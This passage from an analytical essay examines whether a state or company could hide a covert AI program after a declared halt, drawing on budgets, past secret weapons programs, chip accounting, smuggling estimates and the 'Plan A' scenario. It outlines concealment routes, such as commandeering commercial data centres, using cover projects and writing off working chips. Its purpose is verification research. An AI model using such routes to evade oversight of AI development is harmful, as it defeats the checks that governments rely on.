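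That would pay for about half of one large data centre. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including the chips. A share of this size paid for the only atomic bombs in the world in 1945, but a government that spent the same share today would be well behind the largest AI companies.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Not all of that is for AI, but the full amount is almost seven times the total for the two intelligence programs.

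A state program wouldn't need to match four companies or serve customers. Anthropic is a more useful comparison, because its $70.7 billion in commitments falls due in the same twelve months as fiscal 2027. If research and internal use still took about two-thirds of its computing, their share of the commitments would be about $47 billion.

| Program | Cost, $ billion | Share of 2026 intelligence total | Share of 2027 intelligence request | Share of 2027 request for developing and buying weapons |
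|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt data centre, paid for over three years | 17 a year | 15% | 13% | 2% |
| The same data centre, paid for in one year | 50 | 46% | 38% | 7% |
| Research share of Anthropic's commitments | 47 a year | 43% | 36% | 6% |
| Four technology companies' planned investment | 725 a year | 665% | 550% | 97% |

Intelligence agencies would struggle to pay for a competitive program out of their budgets. To free up $47 billion in 2027, they would have to cut more than a third of the rest of their budget request, which includes satellites and spies. Congress could give them extra money instead, but the published budget total would then jump.

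The government could hide a program much more easily in the rest of the defence budget. The 2027 request includes over $750 billion for developing and buying weapons and other military systems, compared with less than $400 billion in recent years. A $47 billion program would be only about an eighth of that increase, and the government could divide it among several budget lines.

A steady intelligence budget is weak evidence that a state has no covert AI program. Suppose, for illustration, that a covert project has a 30 per cent chance of being funded through the two intelligence programs, and that the budget total would then have a two-in-three chance of jumping noticeably. The chance of detecting the project this way would be only 20 per cent, so a year without a jump should raise a rival's confidence that no project exists from 80 per cent to 83 per cent.

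### Hiding chips, power and people

Spending is the easiest part of a program to disguise, but false accounts can't hide a substation or increase a chip factory's output by a million chips. A new site the size of the one in Abilene would need more than a gigawatt of power, and only a few companies could supply its processors. A front company could order them, but it would immediately become one of those suppliers' larger customers, and they would want to know who it was.

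Researchers would be hard to hide too. During World War II, physicists often disappeared into secret work and their colleagues thought little of it, but such disappearances would stand out more in peacetime. The US government has also lost the lead in computing that it had for much of the Cold War, and its El Capitan supercomputer is much smaller than xAI's largest machine. It is therefore unlikely that an agency has secretly built a system from scratch that is better than the companies' models.

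A state could announce a large computing project for another purpose, such as weather forecasting or simulating nuclear weapons, and use part of it to train a frontier model. Outsiders would see the money, the chips and the building, but would already have an innocent explanation for them. The 2027 defence request lists AI and data infrastructure among the president's priorities, so new military data centres would not look odd.

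A government could also take over capacity that companies have already built. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies put government orders first. If an agency quietly took part of a commercial data centre, it would need no new building, grid connection or chip order. Matching Anthropic's rate of spending on research computing in early 2026 would cost about $12 billion a year, or 11 per cent of the total intelligence budget.

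The company's accounts might not reveal the arrangement either. American securities law lets the heads of security agencies exempt companies from some bookkeeping duties when those companies cooperate on national security matters. Customers might notice slower service, but a developer could blame that on a shortage of chips.

The argument that a secret program would be conspicuous is strongest for a newly built one. It is much weaker for a country that already has large AI companies, because taking over their capacity leaves few physical traces. Secrecy would then depend mainly on people. Technicians could keep the machines running without knowing their purpose, much as the operators at Oak Ridge did. The researchers and some of the company's managers would have to know. A rival would probably learn more from a source among them than from any published budget.

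China publishes even less about its spending. It announces one defence figure each year, about 1.78 trillion yuan ($245 billion) for 2025, with hardly any breakdown, and it gives no total for intelligence. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China's real military spending was 40 to 90 per cent higher than the official figure, or between $330 billion and $450 billion. The $120 billion difference between the ends of that range is larger than the whole American intelligence budget, and would pay for two gigawatt-scale data centres at Huang's prices.

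## How long secret weapons programs stayed hidden

Several governments have admitted to weapons programs they once hid, and outsiders have documented others. The dates give a rough idea of how long a state can keep a large project secret. In this table, a program counts as confirmed once outsiders had conclusive evidence that it existed, even if the government still denied it.

| Program | Start | First outside suspicion | Confirmation | What exposed it | Years from start to confirmation |
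|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons (expanded program) | 1971 | 1975 | 1989 | A defector | 18 |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | 1974 | 1977 | 1993 | The government's own announcement | 19 |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | From the outset | 1991 | A defector, and inspectors after a lost war | 9 |
| Iran's Natanz plant | About 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | An exile group, then inspectors | 2 |
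| Syria's reactor | 2001 | About 2005 | 2007 | Photographs taken inside | 6 |
| Iran's Fordow plant | 2006 | Within a year or so | 2009 | Intelligence agencies | 3 |
| China's silo fields | 2020 | 2021 | 2021 | Commercial satellite images | 1 |
| False alarm: Iraq in 2003 | None (work had ended in 1991) | 2002 | Disproved in 2004 | A search after the invasion | – |

There seems to be no systematic study of detection times for covert nuclear programs. The closest work is about whether outsiders would find a program, or how big it could get before they did. Miller (2022), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a weapons program is more likely to come to light if the country also has a civil nuclear energy program. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) roughly estimates the largest undeclared stockpile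 or production effort that might escape notice.

### Programs that outsiders missed

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971 its leaders approved a huge expansion, and four months later they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling them. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) counts 40 to 50 facilities in the expanded program. Many belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines.

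Outsiders had clues about the Soviet biological weapons program. The Boston Globe reported in 1975 that American intelligence suspected several Soviet plants of being part of it. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible for years. In a 1998 Izvestiya article, *Everything That They Say About Us Is a Myth*, Valentin Yevstigneyev, the general who ran the military's biological directorate until 1992, still denied that the laboratory had leaked anthrax. He said he had compared three explanations on a computer and that sabotage had scored highest.

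Doubt about the Soviet biological weapons program ended in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the defection to March of that year. Few people even inside the Soviet state had known about the program. Zilinskas describes a two-volume study, based on interviews with former senior military planners, that never uses the word "biological".

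The Soviet biological weapons program continued after it was exposed. American and British leaders and officials raised the program with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying it. Russia admitted in September 1992 that the violations had continued until that March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992).

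Iraq hid its nuclear work from inspectors who were in the country. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method most experts thought obsolete. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre but saw only the buildings Iraq declared.

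Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya had a 150 MW substation, enough for one of the data center buildings at Abilene. Iraq put the substation several kilometres away and ran the cables underground. Foreign analysts didn't learn what the plant was for until after the 1991 Gulf War, when a defector described the program and inspectors tracked down the equipment.

### Programs found during construction

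Iran began building an enrichment plant at Natanz around 2001. An exiled opposition group revealed it within about two years, in August 2002, and the IAEA visited the following February. But Iran had been working on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, since 1985, so outsiders took about seventeen years to discover that research.

Iran built its next enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain. Western intelligence agencies watched it for some time before the American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009. The plant had not yet enriched any uranium.

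Syria built walls and a false roof around its reactor to hide its resemblance to a North Korean one. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images by about 2005 but could not tell what it was. Israel obtained photographs of the interior in 2007 and bombed the reactor that September, before it started up.

China's missile silos stayed hidden for the shortest time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* (2021), the first shelters went up over holes near Yumen between March and October 2020. By the summer of 2021, private analysts had found three fields with about 300 apparent silos. The shelters kept out sandstorms and hid the work beneath, but they also revealed its purpose, because analysts had already seen similar shelters at a missile training area.

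The case may make detection look easier than it is, because China had not pledged to avoid building silos and may have wanted others to see them. The political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg mention that possibility in Good Authority, and they think the American military probably knew about the fields long before the public did.

### The American halt of 1969

An honest AI developer might have trouble proving that it had stopped work after a halt. The United States had the same problem after President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the country would end its offensive biological weapons program. Over the next three years, it destroyed its biological agents and munitions in front of American and foreign reporters. The Army also handed over weapons laboratories to the National Cancer Institute.

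Four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited some of these laboratories in August 1972. The conversion had hardly begun, so the building looked much as the Army had left it. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was fair, because the United States could still use the laboratories for weapons and so had not yet given much proof that it wouldn't.

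Soviet officials could also explain away an empty laboratory by saying that the work had moved. Zilinskas thinks that Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the Soviet program, probably told colleagues that the Pentagon had transferred its research to private companies and universities. The story was plausible because drug companies grow microbes in large tanks, as a weapons plant would, and keep outsiders away from their processes to protect trade secrets. The Soviet Union was about to hide its own program behind a civilian drug organisation, so its planners may have assumed the Americans had done the same.

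The KGB told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that American weapons work was continuing. Some of them thought these briefings were crude propaganda. The Soviet government had a long record of such claims, and slides for a book talk published by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, list dozens of fraudulent Soviet accusations of germ warfare. It is therefore hard to tell how many officials really doubted Nixon and how many said they did because it was useful.

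American deception gave the Soviets another reason for doubt. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon announced the end of the offensive biological weapons program, they used a double agent for more than a year to tell Moscow, falsely, that the program was secretly continuing. Leitenberg says that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and that the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

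It is unclear how much difference this made. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, which suggests that the false stories may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true if the deception influenced which weapons the Soviet Union made but not whether it made them. Leitenberg also points out that the available Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 onwards, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

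Some Soviet officials also stood to gain from believing that the American program continued. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Senior intelligence officers would have known that the American program had ended, according to Zilinskas, but military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to help generals get funding. Such ambition probably mattered more than the double agent.

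Soviet intelligence never found a secret American program between 1971 and 1992. Suppose that Soviet analysts were initially 20 per cent confident that the United States had stopped, and that their spies had a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a program if one existed. Twenty years without a discovery should have raised their confidence to 67 per cent. But if they believed that any continuing work had moved to private laboratories where no spy could find it, their confidence should have stayed at 20 per cent.

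### Visits to drug companies

A Soviet delegation toured four American sites in December 1991. One member, Biopreparat's deputy head Ken Alibek, later wrote that he came home convinced the United States had no biological weapons program, but that officials in Moscow wanted a report saying it did. Alibek moved to the United States the next year, so he had some reason to tell a story Americans would like.

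In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a broader set of visits in what became known as the Trilateral Statement. Under the terms given in the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), visitors could go to any non-military biological site at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as they respected commercial secrets. After the first visits in Russia, Russian experts would get comparable access in the other two countries. The three governments left visits to military sites for a working group to arrange.

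The sites Russian experts chose to visit in the United States in early 1994 included two that belonged to Pfizer. One was the company's main research centre, according to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG). The other was a plant at Vigo, Indiana, which the Army had built during the Second World War to fill anthrax bombs. The war ended before the plant made any, and Pfizer later used it to produce antibiotics.

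These visits let the Russians test their theory at companies they chose. Finding only ordinary drug research would be good evidence about those buildings, but it would not rule out weapons work elsewhere in a large industry. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that the accusation of weapons work in universities and companies was still being made under Vladimir Putin.

The visits in Russia resolved more questions about civilian sites than military ones. British and American experts visited five non-military sites between November 1992 and January 1994, according to Hansard (1994), the record of Britain's Parliament. Western programs that helped convert Biopreparat's facilities later provided assurance that the facilities were doing legitimate work. But the working group on military sites had met only twice by 1999, both times in 1994, according to a minister in Hansard (1999). Leitenberg says Russia dragged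 out the talks until they ended in 1996. Three military laboratories remained closed to outsiders.

In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret American research on germ weapons, which the government described as defensive. In *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, Rissanen (2002) cites diplomatic sources who said the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty allows defensive research, but secret defensive research would look much like cheating to a suspicious rival.

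### Iraq and South Africa after they stopped

Iraq's nuclear program ended in 1991. That summer Iraq also destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons, secretly and with few records, so it could not later prove what it had destroyed. It had also lied to inspectors for years.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most thought it was rebuilding its nuclear program. Part of the evidence was a defector's invented account of mobile germ laboratories. The IAEA reported on 7 March 2003 that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and an American-led search team confirmed in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

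South Africa gave outsiders much more to check. It is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Nuclear Weapons Programs Worldwide*. A Soviet satellite photographed its test site in 1977, but the United States had little firm information about the program. In MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*, the political scientist Vipin Narang calls South Africa "every hider's inspiration."

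South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs before it began declaring its nuclear material to the IAEA in 1991, but it did not admit they had existed until March 1993. Although it had shredded its weapon designs, it had kept the operating records of its enrichment plant, and it let inspectors go anywhere and interview staff.

The records mattered because enrichment separates uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, without creating or destroying any. In a hypothetical case, a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If inspectors find 99.5 tonnes of waste with 0.3 per cent uranium-235, the waste contains 298.5 kilograms, so the enriched product should contain the other 412.5. If the state declares only 400, 12.5 kilograms are missing, about half of what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

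An error of 0.01 percentage points in measuring the waste would explain 10 of those 12.5 kilograms. South Africa's figures did not balance at first either, and inspectors spent many months going through old records before finding its declaration consistent with what the plant could have produced. South Africa therefore had stronger evidence for its claim than Iraq, which could offer nothing better than an empty building.

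### What the dates suggest about detection

Natanz, Fordow, the Syrian reactor and the silo fields were all big construction projects. Outsiders confirmed all four after a combined 12 years of secret building, or one discovery for every three years. On the constant-rate model, that gives a 28 per cent chance of discovery within a year, close to the 30 per cent assumed for a state program in earlier examples.

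Outsiders did much worse when they could see some of a program's buildings but could not tell what they were for. The Soviet program lasted 18 years before the defection, Iraq's lasted 9 years before the war exposed it, and South Africa's lasted about 16 years and ended without anyone exposing it. If only the Soviet case counts as a peacetime discovery, the rate is one discovery in 43 combined years, or about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, a rival that was 80 per cent confident a state had stopped would be only 80.4 per cent confident after a year without findings, compared with 84.8 per cent for a construction project.

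One discovery is very little evidence, and the true chance could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent a year. These are also famous cases rather than a fair sample, and they exclude any program that nobody has found, which makes detection look easier than it is. On the other hand, intelligence agencies knew about some of these sites before they told the public.

Suspicion usually came much sooner than proof, but it was unreliable. Foreign governments suspected the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa of running secret weapons programs within about four years of the programs starting. They also suspected the United States after 1969, and Iraq and South Africa after 1991, when all three had ended their programs.

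### How AI differs

A secret AI program would not leave the radioactive traces that have helped nuclear inspectors. Syria cleared away its bombed reactor and put up a new building, but the IAEA still found uranium particles there in 2008. The operator of a training run, by contrast, can delete its records. Some of the IAEA's other methods, such as searching public sources, do not depend on radioactivity, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, thinks they could be adapted for AI.

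A centrifuge plant the size of Fordow needs a few megawatts of electricity at most, whereas the AI data center at Abilene needs more than a gigawatt. That makes a new AI site harder to hide than a centrifuge plant, and more like a field of missile silos. However, Iraq hid a power supply at Tarmiya that was big enough for a modern AI building, though only from the satellites of the 1980s.

The chip supply should also help a rival detect a secret AI program. Iraq and Iran could buy parts for their weapons programs from many small firms or make their own, but only a few companies can produce advanced AI chips in large numbers.

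A large civilian industry may provide more cover for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Weapons programs were detected better in countries with nuclear energy, and Miller attributes this largely to policies that governments adopted because they feared civil programs would lead to bombs. AI companies face no comparable international inspections.

A rival would also have less time to discover a secret AI project. It took six years to identify the Syrian reactor, which was still soon enough because the reactor had not started up. Abilene's first building took only sixteen months. At the rate for construction projects, a rival would have a 36 per cent chance of discovering a secret site in that time. If a state used data centres it already had, the slower rate would be a better guide, and a six-month training run would have about a 1 per cent chance of being discovered before it finished.

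## How large a secret AI program could be

Even if a rival can't find a covert project, it may be able to work out how big one could be. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and the most important belong to one company, TSMC in Taiwan. Chip accounting starts with everything the factories have made and subtracts the chips that analysts can trace to a known owner. The remainder is the most that a secret program could hold:

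Largest possible hidden stock = chips made − chips traced − chips shown to be destroyed

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce an AI treaty, applies this method to public data. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, analysts could trace 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. Much of the other 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary businesses and universities, but a cautious rival has to allow for the possibility that a single project has them all.

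Analysts can more easily find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI's map of data centres covers about 45 per cent of the world's AI computing, and for roughly another third analysts may know the owner but not the building. Owners could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. If they wrote off 2 per cent of 20 million chips, 400,000 would leave the count, and inspectors would have to see those chips to be sure that none still worked.

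Searching for buildings can lower the limit further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, judges that sites above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. *How to Catch a GPU* accepts that hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but doubts that a rival could completely rule out a site of that size if its owner actively concealed it.

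Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that spreading training over many small sites makes it harder to detect by site size, but at a cost that rises with scale. Counting chips doesn't depend on site size, which is a good reason to count chips as well as look for large sites.

### The Plan A estimate

The most detailed public estimate of the size of a covert project comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Its 2026 scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

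*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two countries would check on each other. They would put inspectors in the chip factories, trace existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and then move those chips to data centres that both sides could audit. The scenario estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

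The authors also estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and did so competently, it could hide 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing (80 per cent interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The story itself assumes a secret project of about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, which is 0.25 per cent of the world's total of about 200 million.

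The same percentages correspond to very different amounts of hardware now and in the scenario. The power figures below are based on 130 MW per 100,000 H100s.

| Share of the world's AI computing that is hidden | If the world has 20 million H100e, as now | If it has 200 million, as in the scenario | Power needed in the scenario, with H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low end of the estimate) | 20,000 | 200,000 | 260 MW |
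| 0.25% (assumed in the story) | 50,000 | 500,000 | 650 MW |
| 1.4% (high end of the estimate) | 280,000 | 2.8 million | 3,640 MW |
| 5% (about what public records leave untraced) | 1 million | 10 million | 13,000 MW |

A project of 500,000 H100e would have more than ten times the capacity of El Capitan, the American nuclear-weapons computer. Newer chips would need less power than the table shows. Four of the buildings at Abilene provide about 500,000 H100e with roughly 590 MW. If the project were as efficient as Google's newest building in Omaha, its computers would need about 360 MW, or 430 to 500 MW with cooling and other overheads. Chips made in 2029 should be more efficient still, so a rival searching for a 650 MW site might be looking for one that is too big.

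According to the scenario, a project of this size would need more than ten years to become decisive. The scenario projects that the chance of discovery would grow over that time, partly because lie detectors and methods for checking what chips are doing may improve. Even without those improvements, it rates discovery as very likely, though with less confidence.

The history of secret weapons programs suggests that a decade's delay is much more reassuring if the hidden chips need a new building. At the detection rate for large construction projects, a rival would have a 96 per cent chance of finding a secret program within ten years. At the much slower rate for programs in buildings that outsiders could see but not identify, the chance would be about 21 per cent.

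### What smugglers have managed

Smuggling is real-world evidence of how many chips can go missing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

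The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing at the time, twice what Plan A expects to be untraceable. Even the low end is about 1.3 per cent, close to the top of Plan A's range. Plan A's estimate therefore depends on much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far. The comparison is a little unfair, because the smugglers had two years or more and sold to many buyers, and no single project is known to have held all those chips.

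Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said smugglers had diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. It then reduced the total for false claims and failed deliveries, and scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had noticed:

Chips smuggled = diverted chips that really arrived / share of smuggling that comes to light

If 150,000 H100e of the reported total really arrived and a quarter of smuggling is discovered, the true total is 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if only a tenth is discovered, and under 190,000 if four-fifths is. Epoch AI uses these shares as its central value and limits, and chose them partly by looking at how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate of missing chips is therefore very sensitive to a number that nobody has measured.

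The other calculation multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by how many chips each one sells. Selling the chips isn't illegal inside China, so dealers can advertise, and reporters counted 70 to 100 of them in 2024. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, compared with about 530,000 from the calculation based on cases of diversion. But a government that wanted chips for a secret program could avoid the dealers, and this calculation would then miss those chips.

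ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts smuggling at about 452,000 H100e. Its agreement with the other estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because both draw on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. A single criminal case also raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, when prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

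### Megaspeed

Chip accounting can be applied to a single firm, as in the investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 were equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, though its model doesn't rule out that none of them went to China.

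The US government has been trying to explain the discrepancy since 2024. The Commerce Department opened an investigation that year and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

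Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments of chips for eight months after the ban. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission. Megaspeed says it has obeyed the law, and no court has found otherwise. Singapore's police found too little evidence of an offence over false declarations about server purchases, but inquiries into Megaspeed and six people continue, according to NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026).

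The case also shows how much chip accounting depends on the seller and the investigators. Unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* say that Nvidia's top lawyer called the official in charge of export controls about the case in 2025. Within weeks, the official's staff needed his approval to ask Nvidia for information. The sources don't establish that the call caused this restriction, and the agency says it strictly enforces the rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

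If the missing chips went to one secret project, they would give it 111,000 H100e, more than a fifth of what the Plan A story assumes. Two years after opening its investigation, the American government still hadn't said publicly where the chips were. It had the seller's records and help from the police in Singapore, which a rival checking on a hostile state might not have.

### Chinese chips and rented chips

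Sales records from Nvidia and TSMC don't cover chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to total computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips.

| Source | Central estimate, H100e | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
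| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate estimate for ChinaTalk, based on how much computing Chinese models would need, came to nearly the same total. Even so, the person who made the count would be surprised if it were accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the domestic computing power. The figures for Chinese chips come largely from company reports, so they are more reliable than the smuggling estimates as long as the companies report honestly. But the range for domestic chips is 540,000 H100e wide. A state could build the whole Plan A project from Huawei chips within that margin of error, so Plan A needs inspectors inside Chinese factories, and its estimate would mean little without them.

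With rented chips, observers may know the owner and the building but not the user. Chinese companies use large data centres in Southeast Asia, and American export rules generally allowed this. ChinaTalk doubts that this capacity suits large training runs, because long distances delay communication. Chinese companies could still use it for experiments, or to free up chips in China for training.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, that requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Sellers also need additional licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

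If every operator complied, the rule could identify the users of about a third of the computing available to China. Their names would help the American government more than anyone else, but wouldn't show what the users were doing. The named user could also be a shell company standing in for the real customer. An early test may be a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027, which is expected to serve a large Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.

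### Whether a small program could be enough

A limit on hidden chips is reassuring only if a small number of chips can't do much harm. One critic in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario thinks researchers will probably discover a learning method so efficient that modest hardware is enough. Plan A makes this worse in one respect, because it requires AI research to be public, so a secret project could use every new idea without having to discover it.

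Another participant replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power, so a small project would gain much less from that progress. That is hard to reconcile with the study by Peter Barnett that Scher draws on, which found that a single server was enough to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models. But some innovations bring different gains at large scale, so one developed on a single server may still need a much larger computer to be of much use.

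The Plan A estimate depends heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress. Suppose a dangerous system would take ten times as much computing as the secret project has. If better methods halve the requirement every year, the project could build the system in a little over three years. Delaying that for a decade would require efficiency to grow by no more than about 26 per cent a year. Plan A tries to slow this progress, and *Introducing Plan A* accepts that a deal without trust becomes impossible once a few scattered supercomputers are enough to build a dangerous system.

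DeepSeek is the usual example of a small program that did more than outsiders expected. Its models surprised American officials in early 2025, but its hardware hadn't been much of a secret. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says that DeepSeek's parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, put roughly $180 million into two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had as many chips at the time. High-Flyer's founder talked about the chips in interviews in 2023. A rival could have counted the chips correctly and still underestimated the models.

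The chip count may also have been wrong. DeepSeek said it had used only H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for legal sale in China. Gregory Allen questioned this claim in written testimony to a U.S. House committee. He found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large smuggling operations were moving H100s by early 2024. If DeepSeek had better chips than it admitted, its results owed less to clever algorithms, and its case supports counting chips more than it undermines it.

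### The same chips in a company and in a state

If a company or a state tried to hide 500,000 H100e, the servers would cost about $9 billion, going by the hardware in the Supermicro case, and perhaps twice that on the black market. A company would have to hide this spending from its auditors and lenders, but outside estimates of China's military spending are uncertain by more than ten times as much.

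The company's suppliers would also know what they had sold it. If their invoices showed that the company had 2 million H100e, give or take 5 per cent, a missing 500,000 would be five times the margin of error. But ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China has a range 3 million H100e wide, so 500,000 could go missing there without anyone noticing. A company or a state could also secretly use chips without moving them, and counting the chips would not reveal this.

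A state may want outsiders to be unsure how large its AI program is. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* outlines a Chinese strategy of concentrating chips in clusters of 100,000 or more while concealing both weaknesses and strengths. But even armed forces leave some public records. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related purchasing documents that the Chinese military published, and finds that the military was acquiring advanced American chips. These documents cover only the purchases it was willing to advertise.

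Suppose 100 developers have declared a halt and 80 have stopped. Of the 20 covert projects, ten have less than 100,000 H100e, six have between 100,000 and a million, and four have more than a million. In this example, a chip count exposes any company project bigger than the number of chips it leaves untraced, but only half of the state projects above that size, because the others use chips that never entered the count.

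| Chips left untraced | Confidence that a company has no covert project | Confidence that a state has none | Confidence that a company has none above 100,000 H100e | Confidence that a state has none above 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any count | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 million | 83.3% | 81.6% | 93.8% | 91.8% |
| 100,000 | 88.9% | 84.2% | 100% | 94.7% |

Public records leave about a million chips untraced, and with that many missing, the chip count barely changes a rival's view of whether a company or a state is running a secret AI project. Tracing another 900,000 would help much more, especially in detecting large projects at companies. For state projects, a rival would gain more by getting inspectors into chip factories, because the projects it misses in this example run on chips that don't appear in any seller's records.

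## Chinese AI companies between market and state

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese AI developers compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for customers, and they produce many of the same kinds of public evidence, including products, financial accounts, job adverts and large buildings. But China's government can restrict what they publish and secretly demand their help. A rival watching a Chinese company has to allow that this evidence may disappear because the state wants it hidden.

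### Open models and technical papers

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and test it without the developer's knowledge. Developers often publish a technical paper as well. In its December 2024 paper on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek said the final training run had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which works out to about 57 days. The figure did not cover earlier experiments or work on DeepSeek's other chips.

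Even a few published numbers let a rival estimate the size of a training run. Zhipu, a Beijing developer now named Z.ai, gave some in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Its GLM-5.3-Flash model uses 18 billion of its weights at a time and learned from about 30 trillion tokens, which are fragments of text or images. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight in use and each token:

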